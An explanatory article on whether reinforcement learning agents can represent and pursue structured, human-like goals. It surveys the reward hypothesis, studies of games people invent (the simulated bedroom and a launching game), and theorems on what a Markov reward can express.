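# Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn Structured, Human-Like Goals?

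## What a goal is in reinforcement learning, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts on its surroundings, receives a number called the reward as feedback, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns larger rewards. The reward is the only statement of the goal that the method needs. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, steer balloons in the stratosphere and control robots.

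People's goals look rather different from a numerical reward. Someone planning a dinner thinks about the guests, the dishes, the order in which things must happen and a few things to avoid, and can replace the fish with a curry without replanning the whole evening. Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent a goal like that, and about how far an agent that learns from such a number can come to pursue such goals.

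### Reward, return and value

Suppose a kitchen robot's only job is to move a dirty mug from the table to the dishwasher. The *agent* is the program that decides what to do, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being by the door with its gripper empty and the mug on the table. An *action* is something the agent can do next, such as driving to the table or closing the gripper. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 for the action that puts the mug in the dishwasher and 0 for every other action.

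A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a task, consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the current step.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

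$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding a policy that maximizes expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that needs four actions (drive to the table, grasp, drive to the dishwasher, put the mug in) has a return of $0.9^3$, or 0.729. A robot that takes ten actions has a return of $0.9^9$, or about 0.387. Discounting therefore favors the faster route, even though the reward contains no term for speed.

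The return also depends on chance. If the gripper misses one time in five and the robot has to try again, the return varies from run to run and averages about 0.71 from the starting position. That average is the *value* of the starting state under this policy.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the field's working assumption, which researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The phrase "well thought of" leaves much room for argument.

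Sutton's hypothesis is appealing partly because of what it would mean for artificial intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If goals are reward maximisation and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a related and bolder conjecture that perception, knowledge, learning and the other abilities of intelligence can all be understood as serving to maximise reward.

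The other part is convenience. The value $v(s)$ of a state is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that follows:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

An algorithm can therefore work out values step by step from neighbouring states, without searching through whole histories. This method, dynamic programming, works because the reward is Markov. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the field arguably chose its assumptions about goals to keep this calculation easy.

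Some goals fit the scheme easily. In a board game, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But a game's states and scoring are defined in advance, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that people and animals typically start with neither. For someone crossing a busy road, the goal of the moment determines which states are relevant and what counts as success.

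Some researchers now openly criticize the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's unexamined assumptions, and Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Abel, Precup and colleagues began a series of proofs about which goals a Markov reward can express with *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

A reward also has no meaning on its own. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until we know how it ranks ways of behaving. They borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. The reward function is the goal's form, and the preferences over policies that it induces are the goal's meaning. Two quite different reward functions can therefore have the same meaning. Doubling every reward in the mug example, for instance, leaves the robot's best policy unchanged.

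### Goals with parts

A *structured goal* is built from parts by definite rules, so that its meaning follows from the parts and how they are joined. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury. The combined goal leads to a predictable mixture of behaviour, in which the runner still trains but lengthens the practice runs gradually. The goal also combines with new knowledge, so if the runner learns that stretching prevents injuries, the runner starts to stretch.

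A *relational goal* concerns how objects relate to one another. One example is "The medicine is on a shelf higher than the child can reach", which means the same thing with a different shelf, medicine or house.

A *hierarchical goal* is one that a person pursues through subgoals, which may have subgoals of their own. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a hungry person can stop being hungry by cooking, which requires ingredients, and the order in which they get the ingredients does not matter. The paper concludes that programs that infer a person's goal from their actions should look for reward functions composed in this way, because human goals are.

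An agent can't get the same flexibility by combining behaviours it has already learned. Abel and Ho show why with the example of a rat and some cheese. In one situation, the rat wants the big cheese and a small blue one, so it takes a detour on one side to collect both. In another, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, so it takes a detour on the other side. If the rat wants all three and averages the two routes, it may walk straight down the middle and miss both small cheeses. To collect all three, it should combine the goals first and then plan a route.

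Rewarding an agent for reaching subgoals can change which behaviour is optimal. If the kitchen robot gets a bonus each time it picks up the mug, the best policy may be to pick it up and put it down for ever. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a fix in 1999, which Abel and Ho explain using a marathon runner who earns a bonus for beating yesterday's time. The runner must also be penalised for getting slower, or the best plan is to get slower and improve again and again. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has to be a difference of potentials, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ scores how promising each state is. A bonus of this form leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

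### Giving the agent a description of the goal

The robot described so far has one goal, fixed in its reward, and would need new training for a second. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, can handle more than one goal because it takes a description of the goal, $g$, as an extra input and chooses actions based on both the state and the goal. Each training attempt comes with a goal and a matching reward function. The robot might receive "mug in dishwasher" on one attempt and "plate on shelf" on the next, and the same network is trained on both. If the training has gone well, the robot may carry out "plate in dishwasher" *zero-shot*, meaning without any training on that goal.

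The goal $g$ can be a set of coordinates, a photograph of the desired result, a sentence or a formula. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, found that the goal representations in the literature were limited compared with the variety of goals people pursue. All the approaches it reviewed used goals whose completion an observer can check from a single state. An observer can check "the mug is in the dishwasher" this way, but can check "rinse the mug before putting it in" only if the state records the rinsing.

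### The challenge from Davidson and Gureckis

In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Guy Davidson and Todd Gureckis of New York University turned this dissatisfaction into a list of requirements. They accept that the traditional definition of a goal is parsimonious, but find it insufficient both for a person who has to tell a machine what to do and for an agent that invents its own tasks in order to explore and learn. A goal that exists only as a stream of numbers is of little use to either.

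In slides for a talk on the same argument, Davidson and Gureckis name the features that a goal representation ought to have:

- *Abstraction*: the goal can leave details open, either as a whole ("keep the kitchen tidy") or in its parts ("any mug").
- *Temporal extension*: the goal can cover a stretch of time, with an order of events or a condition that must hold throughout.
- *Compositionality*: parts combine into new goals whose meaning follows from the parts.
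- *Grounding*: the terms of the goal connect to what the agent perceives and does.

The table compares the usual representations on each feature. The entries on abstraction, compositionality and grounding follow the two researchers' judgments. The row on time draws on the survey of self-directed agents and on Abel and Ho, who say that temporal logic and reward programs can express time but do not say the same of Markov reward.

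| | Reward function | Goal state or image | Language | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Possible, with engineering effort | Needs a learned encoding that captures the abstraction | Natural | Easy for whatever the program's grammar defines |
| Temporal extension | Awkward when the reward depends only on the current step | One snapshot shows no order of events | Easy to state with "after" or "until" | Available where the grammar has operators for time |
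| Compositionality | Numbers combine, meanings do not | Hard to combine pictures into a general property | Inherent | Follows from the grammar |
| Grounding | Comparatively easy | Comparatively easy | Hard | Hard |

Adding the rewards for two goals does not correspond to joining the goals with "and" or "or". If "the mug is in the dishwasher" and "the baby is still asleep" each give a reward of 1, the sum is 1 for a robot that loads the mug with a crash and wakes the baby, and also 1 for a robot that does nothing. A reward for achieving both goals should be 0 in each case.

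In the table, reward functions and images are close to what the agent senses but do poorly on the other criteria. Sentences and programs have parts and rules for combining them, but somebody or something has to connect terms such as "mug" and "asleep" to camera pixels. Language is also less reliably compositional in trained agents than in theory. Davidson and Gureckis cite work by Felix Hill and colleagues in which an agent generalised to objects held out of its training but not to negations. They contrast it with a temporal-logic approach by Borja León and colleagues that did handle negation. They are most hopeful about programs, but leave open whether programs can scale to diverse environments.

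Their challenge does not show that rewards must be abandoned, because a goal can have rich structure even when the training signal is a single number. For example, the goal might be to put every mug in the dishwasher and then start the machine, staying off the wet floor throughout. A programmer can write a checker that reads the record of a run and returns 1 if the agent did all of this and 0 otherwise. The goal includes objects, an order of events and a prohibition, but the agent receives only a 1 or a 0, and a 0 does not reveal which part went wrong. The structure is in whatever computes the number, and the agent may or may not learn it. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses programs of this general kind to model the games that people make up, and Abel and Ho regard that approach as consistent with Sutton's hypothesis.

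### Three separate questions

**Can a reward express the goal?** A reward function expresses a goal if it ranks ways of behaving in the same order as the goal does. Whether such a function exists is a mathematical question that no amount of training can settle. The answer depends largely on what information the reward can use. For example, a reward for rinsing the mug first is impossible if it depends only on the current state and that state keeps no trace of the rinsing. The reward becomes easy to write if the state records that the mug has been rinsed.

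**Can training produce an agent that pursues the goal, and new goals like it?** A reward can express a goal perfectly without helping the agent learn to achieve it. If the robot receives a reward of 1 only when the whole kitchen is clean, and starts by moving at random, it may never receive a reward to learn from. Success on the training goals is also weak evidence that the agent can achieve other goals in the same family. An agent that has practised a thousand goals may still fail on the next one, whereas the dinner host can take on new goals.

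**Does the agent represent the structure itself?** We cannot tell from returns alone. One robot might track which mugs remain and plan accordingly, while another has memorised a route that happens to pass every mug. In an unchanging kitchen, both would score the same. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with animals. In the experiments that Abel and Ho describe, the experimenter briefly trains a rat to find water in a maze, then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, the experimenter takes this as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps going there, of a habit. We can test a robot the same way by moving the dishwasher.

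The designer of an artificial agent also often supplies part of the goal's structure. A program outside the neural network may split the goal into steps and pass them to the network one at a time. Good behaviour then shows that the whole system can handle structured goals, but not how much of that ability the network has learned. Davidson and Gureckis end their slides with a version of this problem, asking whether a goal belongs to the agent or to its environment. Textbooks place the reward outside the agent, whereas people hold their goals in their own minds.

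## Studies of the goals that people set and pursue

Dinner parties and marathons are useful examples of structured goals, but they were chosen to illustrate that structure. To learn what people's goals are usually like, researchers have to collect some, and few have tried. Molinaro and Collins (2023) note in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that most experiments assign participants a goal and ignore the goals they already have. Davidson, Gureckis, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and their collaborators have built two collections of goals that people made up for themselves.

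### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

For the earlier collection, Davidson and colleagues recruited adults online and put each in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin, a bed, a desk and other household objects. Participants could walk around, open drawers, and pick up, throw and stack objects. Each participant had to invent a single-player game that used only what was in the room, and type in how to play and score it. They could also describe how to prepare the room. They then played their game and could revise it. The researchers contacted 192 people, of whom 114 finished. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, they had 98 games.

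Most of the games involve throwing something. In one, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. In another, the player drops blocks one at a time to build a path from the rug to the desk. Nobody asked the participants to be original or offered to pay them for originality.

The researchers then translated each description by hand into a small programming language, so that they could compare games that people had worded differently. They based this language on the Planning Domain Definition Language, which computer scientists use to state planning problems, and changed it where it could not express elements of the games. Every program contains a scoring rule and one or more *preferences*, which are conditions for the player to satisfy. It may also specify a setup and an ending.

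### One program, line by line

Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022), in *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*, an earlier report on the same games, explain one program in detail. The player gets a point for each dodgeball thrown into the bin and loses a point for every five throws. In a plainer notation than theirs, the program is:

```
1  BALL-IN-BIN: for some dodgeball d and some bin b
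2      once   the player has d in hand
3      hold   d is moving, out of the player's hands
4      once   d is at rest inside b
5  THROW: for some dodgeball d
6      once   the player has d in hand
7      hold   d is moving, out of the player's hands
8      once   d is at rest
9  score = count(BALL-IN-BIN) - count(THROW) / 5
```

Line 1 introduces a preference that applies to any dodgeball and any bin. Lines 2 to 4 describe conditions that must follow one another without a gap. The word `once` marks a single moment, here one when the player has the ball. The word `hold` covers every moment until the next condition comes true, so line 3 requires the ball to keep moving, untouched, for the whole throw. Line 4 completes the sequence when the ball has come to rest in the bin. Without line 3, the program would give a point to a player who carried the ball over and placed it in the bin.

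Lines 5 to 8 repeat the pattern without the bin, so they match every throw, whether or not the ball lands in it. Line 9 counts both kinds of event. A player who throws ten times and lands four balls in the bin scores 4 − 10/5, or 2.

The translation is slightly inaccurate. The participant wanted to lose a whole point at every fifth throw, but the program deducts a fifth of a point for each throw. After three throws and one hit, the participant would presumably count 1 point, while the program gives 0.4.

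The same sequences can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time, and Davidson and colleagues supply the mapping. If $h$ means that the player holds the ball and $m$ that the ball is moving, a throw is

$$h \wedge \mathsf{X}\big((\neg h \wedge m)\ \mathsf{U}\ \neg m\big)$$

where $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next moment" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The player holds the ball, and from the next moment it moves freely until it stops.

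To run a program, the researchers turn it into a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that tracks progress on a task and issues reward according to its current state. It steps through the recording of a session and adds to the score whenever a sequence is complete. A ball in a bin looks the same however it got there, so a Markov reward needs a memory of the earlier steps. The automaton's state provides that memory, just as a record of the rinsing did for the mug.

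### Common parts and one-off ideas

Because all the games were in one notation, the researchers could count what they had in common. They took each `once` or `hold` together with the condition inside it and removed the specific objects, so that holding a ball and holding a block counted as the same structure. This gave 126 structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while exactly half of the structures appeared only once. The most common, with 62 occurrences, was the freely moving object of line 3.

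This is the best evidence so far for two things people mean by "human-like": goals share a small stock of parts, and many also contain something nobody else thought of. Each participant contributed only one game, though, so the count shows that different people use the same parts, but not whether one person reuses them from goal to goal. Some of the uniformity may also come from the translators reusing phrases they had already written.

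The games also make physical sense. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls or threw the laptop. One participant chose a beach ball too large for the bin and specified that it should land on top of it. The programming language also permits physically implausible games, so their absence reflects the participants' common sense.

### A program that invents games

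Davidson and colleagues' grammar allows ball-stacking, along with many bad games. They drew more than six million programs from it at random, using the frequencies found in the human games. Only 11 passed a basic coherence check, which required, for example, that a program use every preference it defines. They then built a generator to see what it would take to produce better games.

The generator starts from a *fitness function*, which estimates how human-like a game $g$ is:

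$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \varphi(g)$$

Here $\varphi(g)$ is a list of 89 features of the program and $\theta$ is a list of learned weights. The features include the program's length, whether any condition is redundant, whether the parts of the game concern the same objects, and whether any participant had ever brought about the conditions it mentions. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random branch of the program and growing a random replacement. For a human game $g^+$ and $K$ corrupted games $g^-_k$, training minimises

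$$-\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(g^-_k)}}$$

This quantity shrinks as the human game's fitness rises above that of the corrupted ones.

An evolutionary search called MAP-Elites then looks for programs with high fitness. It starts with random programs and never copies from the human games. It keeps an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different type of game. The type depends on how many preferences the game has, which of nine typical preferences they resemble, and whether the game has a setup. The search repeatedly takes a game from the archive, alters it or splices in a piece of another, and keeps the result if its slot is empty or holds a less fit game.

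Participants' recorded play had satisfied every component of 75.75% of the games produced by the full generator. Removing the two features based on that play lowered the figure to 29.2%. Removing the splicing operation made the games much less fit. This is weak evidence about how people combine ideas because, as the researchers acknowledge, the programming language is compositional even without splicing.

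A hundred new participants rated the games. The 98 human games occupy only 47 of the archive's slots, so the researchers could compare three groups of 30 games: human games, *matched* games that the generator had placed in the same slots, and *unmatched* games from slots with no human example. Each participant saw three games from each group without knowing where they came from. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for four of the seven questions.

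| | Human games | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Davidson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between human and matched games on any question, but their description of the two as indistinguishable is a little strong. The raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on human-likeness was 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and ratings that noisy can easily hide a real difference. The language model GPT-4 had also reworded every game, including the human ones, which may have removed clues to the author. Even the human games averaged less than 3, the point labelled "moderately human-like".

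The matched games are at least not copies of the human games. The researchers checked which recorded sessions satisfied some part of each game. The human game and its match shared more than half of those sessions in only 7 of the 30 pairs.

The unmatched games are more informative because raters noticed a difference between them and the human games. The true difference is probably larger, since the researchers had dropped the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness. One of the remaining games asks the player to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but subtracts four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin. Its fitness is close to that of the human games, so the 89 features don't fully capture what makes a person's goal coherent. Higher fitness predicted higher ratings for human-likeness and fun but lower ratings for creativity, and the games with the highest fitness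 are simple ball-throwing games.

### Guessing a goal from what someone does

The bedroom is too complicated for a computer to work out the best way of playing each game, so Davidson, Todd and colleagues switched to a two-dimensional game in the style of Angry Birds for their second collection, described in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. The player chooses the power and angle of a single shot and watches the ball bounce off conveyor belts, fall through portals or land in bins. The 100 levels of power and 360 angles give 36,000 possible shots, few enough for a computer to try them all.

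Participants explored each of five layouts, invented a goal for it and assigned points to different outcomes. One person, for example, gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box broken on the way. Participants then recorded at least six attempts at their own goal and rated its difficulty before and after. This produced 394 goals. A language model drafted the programs this time, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

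The researchers measured a goal's complexity by the number of preferences in its program and by the program's total size. More complex goals had a wider range of scores (correlations of 0.50 and 0.39 for the two measures) and rewarded a slightly larger share of the possible shots (0.22 and 0.18). People seem to add clauses to their goals mostly to create bonuses and consolation prizes.

The researchers measured how much precision each goal demanded with a risk score, which compares the score of the best shot with the average score of shots within 2% of its power and 2 degrees of its angle. A goal is riskier when these nearby shots score far worse. Participants did worse on their own riskier goals, with a correlation of −0.52 between risk and average score. Their difficulty ratings reflected risk only after they had played, and then weakly (0.22), so people can evidently state a goal precisely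 without knowing how hard it is.

Davidson and colleagues then asked whether a computer could work out a person's goal from the recorded shots. Given a few candidate goals, their method calculates how probable the shots $d_1, \dots, d_M$ are under each goal $g$ and picks the most probable:

$$P(g \mid d_1, \dots, d_M) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(d_j \mid g)$$

To get $P(d_j \mid g)$, the method runs the goal's program on all 36,000 shots, blurs the scores so that near misses earn some credit, and converts them into probabilities that are higher for higher-scoring shots. The researchers tested it on 354 goals, with two to eight candidates from the same layout. It beat chance for every number of candidates and, with four candidates, in every layout.

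The researchers call this a proof of concept. The right answer was always among the candidates, and the computer had an exact model of the physics. No people made these guesses, so the result doesn't show that people infer goals in this way. The method uses only the score for each shot, not the structure of the programs, so a list of 36,000 numbers would work just as well. The advantage of a program is that a person can write it in a few lines and run it on a layout that nobody has scored.

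Earlier research on how people interpret one another also treated desires as compositional. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2017) modelled an observer who infers such desires from someone's actions, but the goals concerned reaching one or more target locations. Davidson and colleagues describe this approach as relying on a small set of predefined goals. They would like to use goal programs instead, so that an observer could consider far more purposes, but the launching-game method still chooses from a short list.

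### The programs still end in a score

Both kinds of program produce a single number. The bedroom program scores a player's whole session, and the launching-game program scores one shot. Similarly, the more recent *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) uses a language model to turn a goal stated in words, such as making a red ball hit a green object, into a program that returns success or failure and a score between 0 and 1 for partial progress. These programs therefore add structure to reward without replacing it, and an agent could train on any of these scores in the usual way.

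The experimenters required a scoring system, so the 98 games are not evidence that people's goals come with scores. Davidson and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. That is true, but the experimenter is still the one adding the score. A child who builds a "truck carrier truck", one of the paper's examples of a spontaneous goal, may have no points in mind.

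### Breaking a task into subgoals

A program such as the dodgeball game defines what counts as success, and the player does the planning. Much of human planning involves choosing intermediate goals. In *Optimal behavioral hierarchy* (2014), Solway, Diuk and colleagues taught people which places in an imaginary town were next to each other, then asked where a bus stop would be most useful for making deliveries. The town had two clusters of places joined by a bottleneck, and people tended to choose the bottleneck. This fits the researchers' mathematical account, in which the best way to divide up tasks is the one that makes the whole range of likely tasks easiest to solve.

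Several theories predict that people will choose bottlenecks as subgoals, so bottlenecks alone can't tell the theories apart. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues therefore used a more varied set of maps. They proposed that people choose subgoals that reduce the effort of planning without making the route much worse. People's choices fitted this proposal better than two rival theories, but a simple rule of thumb, choosing a place that lies on many of the shortest routes, fitted best.

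In these experiments, the subgoals come from the map and the limits of the planner, and are not part of the final goal. A reward function that leaves out subgoals therefore represents what the person wants just as accurately. Molinaro and Collins describe two ways a learner could find subgoals for itself. It can learn from experience that reaching a certain state usually leads to success, or work this out by planning, without having visited the state before.

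People also stick to goals when they shouldn't. In experiments that Molinaro and Collins review, participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they had set off, a disruption moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept to the original plan. An agent that maximised its return would have switched. If "human-like" includes this kind of commitment, a designer may not want an agent to be fully human-like.

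### Whether motivation is a single quantity

People and animals have many needs at once, and these needs change. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* gives the example of a rat that prefers one set of routes through a maze when it is hungry and another when it is thirsty. Critics of the reward hypothesis see this as a reason to doubt that a single number drives behaviour.

*Homeostatic* theories start from the body's need to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. A gap between the actual value and the set point creates a drive. In the version Molinaro and Collins describe, reward is whatever reduces the gap, which explains why a burger appeals less after a large meal. They also cite evidence that the brain responds less to food when a person is full.

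Several drives can still produce one reward. Suppose $h_i$ is the current level of need $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point. A simple drive function measures the overall distance from the set points, and the reward is the reduction in that distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^2}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a total drive of 5. Drinking its fill would lower the drive to 3, for a reward of 2. Eating its fill would lower it only to 4, for a reward of 1, so the animal does better to drink first. After it drinks, the same meal gives a reward of 3. The animal's priorities change with its condition, but the function stays the same and always outputs a single number.

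Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, even if the drives' relative importance depends on context, because the context can be included in the state. They object instead that drives behave like limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within bounds, and doing so especially well does not make up for starving.

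Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose a day of foraging yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk of death, staying in the burrow yields nothing and is safe, and the animal can accept an average risk of 1%. Foraging every day exceeds that limit. Tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to forage yields 5 units on average at exactly 1% risk, which is the most food the animal can get within the limit. No single reward can rank the coin toss above both fixed choices, because its expected reward is halfway between theirs.

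The mathematics is sound, and the point follows more generally from theorems about rewards with several dimensions. Its application to animals is less certain. The example limits average risk, but the lethal limits that motivate it apply to an animal's actual temperature or blood sugar at a given moment. An ordinary reward can handle those limits, for instance by ending when the animal dies. Hamidi and Deacon call their reframing largely conceptual. Finding out whether real drives work like a budget for average risk would require observing animals.

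Evidence from the brain is suggestive at best. A long-standing theory holds that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine broadcast a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, as one signal for the whole brain. Hamidi and Deacon cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who report that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a situation, and Weber and colleagues (2025), who describe several independent reward pathways that carry information about the state of the body to the dopamine system. These findings count against a uniform signal, but they don't rule out a single overall quantity, because errors about separate features can add up to one total.

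Dulberg and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison by simulating agents that had to keep several bodily quantities near their set points. One kind of agent learned from a single combined measure of success. The other had a separate learning module for each need, and the modules competed to choose the next action. Hamidi and Deacon report that the agents with competing modules did better in complex, changing environments. This was partly because the modules' conflicting demands led the agents to try more things, without any extra instruction to explore.

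The result is a good argument for building agents out of modules but a poor one against scalar reward, since each module still maximises its own scalar reward. Both kinds of agent also had the same overall task of keeping every need satisfied. A single measure described that task well enough for the researchers to compare the agents, but it was less useful as a training signal. The simulations therefore provide evidence about whether training works, but leave open whether a reward can express the goal.

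### Whose goals, and in whose language

Both collections consist of playful goals with clear rules. The researchers discarded bedroom games that were too vague, and participants in the launching-game study were asked for goals that could be measured objectively. Many everyday goals lack such clear rules. Davidson and colleagues admit that they don't know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that such a goal may correspond to a range of programs, each with some probability.

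The participants were adults paid to take part online, although the bedroom was meant to evoke children's play. Children might have created quite different games. Hart, Kosoy and colleagues (2022) compared children and adults in a creative search task and found that children spent more of their time exploring. The children explored a smaller region of the possibilities but came up with more unique products within it. The balance between common parts and one-off ideas in the 98 games may therefore be specific to adults.

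The hand translation is harder to assess. Davidson and colleagues checked it by running each program on the play of the participant who invented the game. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their translated game, and 56 satisfied all of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but when a participant didn't satisfy a component, the check can't show whether the cause was a faulty translation or a bad throw. It would also miss small discrepancies like the one in the dodgeball game.

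The researchers also built up the language while looking at the games it had to describe, and left out two that were too complex, so it is no surprise that it fits the rest. They do not claim that its basic terms match the ones people think in, and a program can describe a goal accurately without anything like that program existing in the person's head. A stricter test would finalize the language first, then collect new goals in a new setting and count how many it can express. The launching-game study came closest to this, but its researchers adapted the language to the new environment before using it.

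## Theorems about what a single reward number can express

The programs that Davidson and colleagues wrote for people's invented games all end in a score. Since 2021, several groups have published theorems about whether every goal can be expressed as a score. Their answers seem to conflict mostly because the groups made different choices about what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward may depend on.

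### What Alice wants and what Bob receives

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice has to turn her task into a reward function for Bob. To find out whether she always can, we need a definition of a task that doesn't already contain a reward. The researchers offer three:

- *A set of acceptable policies*: Alice sorts Bob's possible policies into good and bad.
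- *A policy ordering*: Alice ranks the policies and may leave some pairs unranked.
- *A trajectory ordering*: Alice ranks trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

A reward function expresses the task if it puts the values of policies, or the returns of trajectories, in the order Alice wants. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must have the highest possible value and all others must have less. A looser rule lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The reward must be Markov, and the policies are deterministic, meaning Bob always takes the same action in the same state.

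Naming only the best policy would be simpler for Alice, but it would leave out her preferences among the other policies. Suppose Bob moves around a small grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, then walking into the fire and standing still forever are both just wrong, although Alice surely prefers that Bob stand still.

Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three definitions, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

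### One room swept, the other mopped

The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, in which the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen and switches between the kitchen and the hall at every step, whatever it does there. In each room it either sweeps or mops. Its owner wants one room swept and the other mopped, and doesn't care which is which.

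The robot has four policies. Write SM for sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall, and so on. SM and MS are good, while SS and MM are bad. Because the robot's actions don't affect where it goes next, the value of a policy is simply the discounted reward it collects in the kitchen, $K$, plus the discounted reward it collects in the hall, $H$. For example, $V(SM) = K(S) + H(M)$. Adding up the two good policies gives

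$$V(SM) + V(MS) = K(S) + H(M) + K(M) + H(S) = V(SS) + V(MM)$$

If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can express the owner's wish. For example, if the owner gives a reward of 1 for sweeping the kitchen and 1 for mopping the hall, SM is the best of the four policies, but MS, which is just as acceptable, is the worst.

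The example doesn't depend on the robot's fixed route. Abel and colleagues report that no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities. In a Markov decision process, the best action in one state doesn't depend on which of the best actions the agent picks in another. So if sweeping and mopping are each part of some best policy in both rooms, every combination of them is best. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task of having a robot on a grid pick any direction and always move that way.

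A little memory solves the problem, as it did when the state recorded that the mug had been rinsed. Suppose the state of the hall also records what the robot has just done in the kitchen. The reward can then be 1 for mopping the hall after sweeping the kitchen, 1 for sweeping the hall after mopping the kitchen, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both good policies have a value of $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots$, or about 4.74, and both bad policies have a value of 0.

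So the theorem concerns a goal together with a description of the world, and a designer who changes the description may get a different answer. The theorem also doesn't apply to every environment, although Abel and Ho restate it informally as if it did. For example, an environment with only one action has only one policy, and any reward makes that policy optimal.

### A test for expressible tasks

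Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a given task is expressible. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight on each state and action is how often the policy is expected to use it, with later uses discounted. If $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is that weight, then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist.

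For a set of acceptable policies, the test needs to compare the good policies only with the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but a single good policy has only eight such neighbours. This works because an agent can improve any bad policy one state at a time until it reaches the best policy. The last bad policy before it reaches a good one is a neighbour, so if all the neighbours are worse than the good policies, every other bad policy must be worse too.

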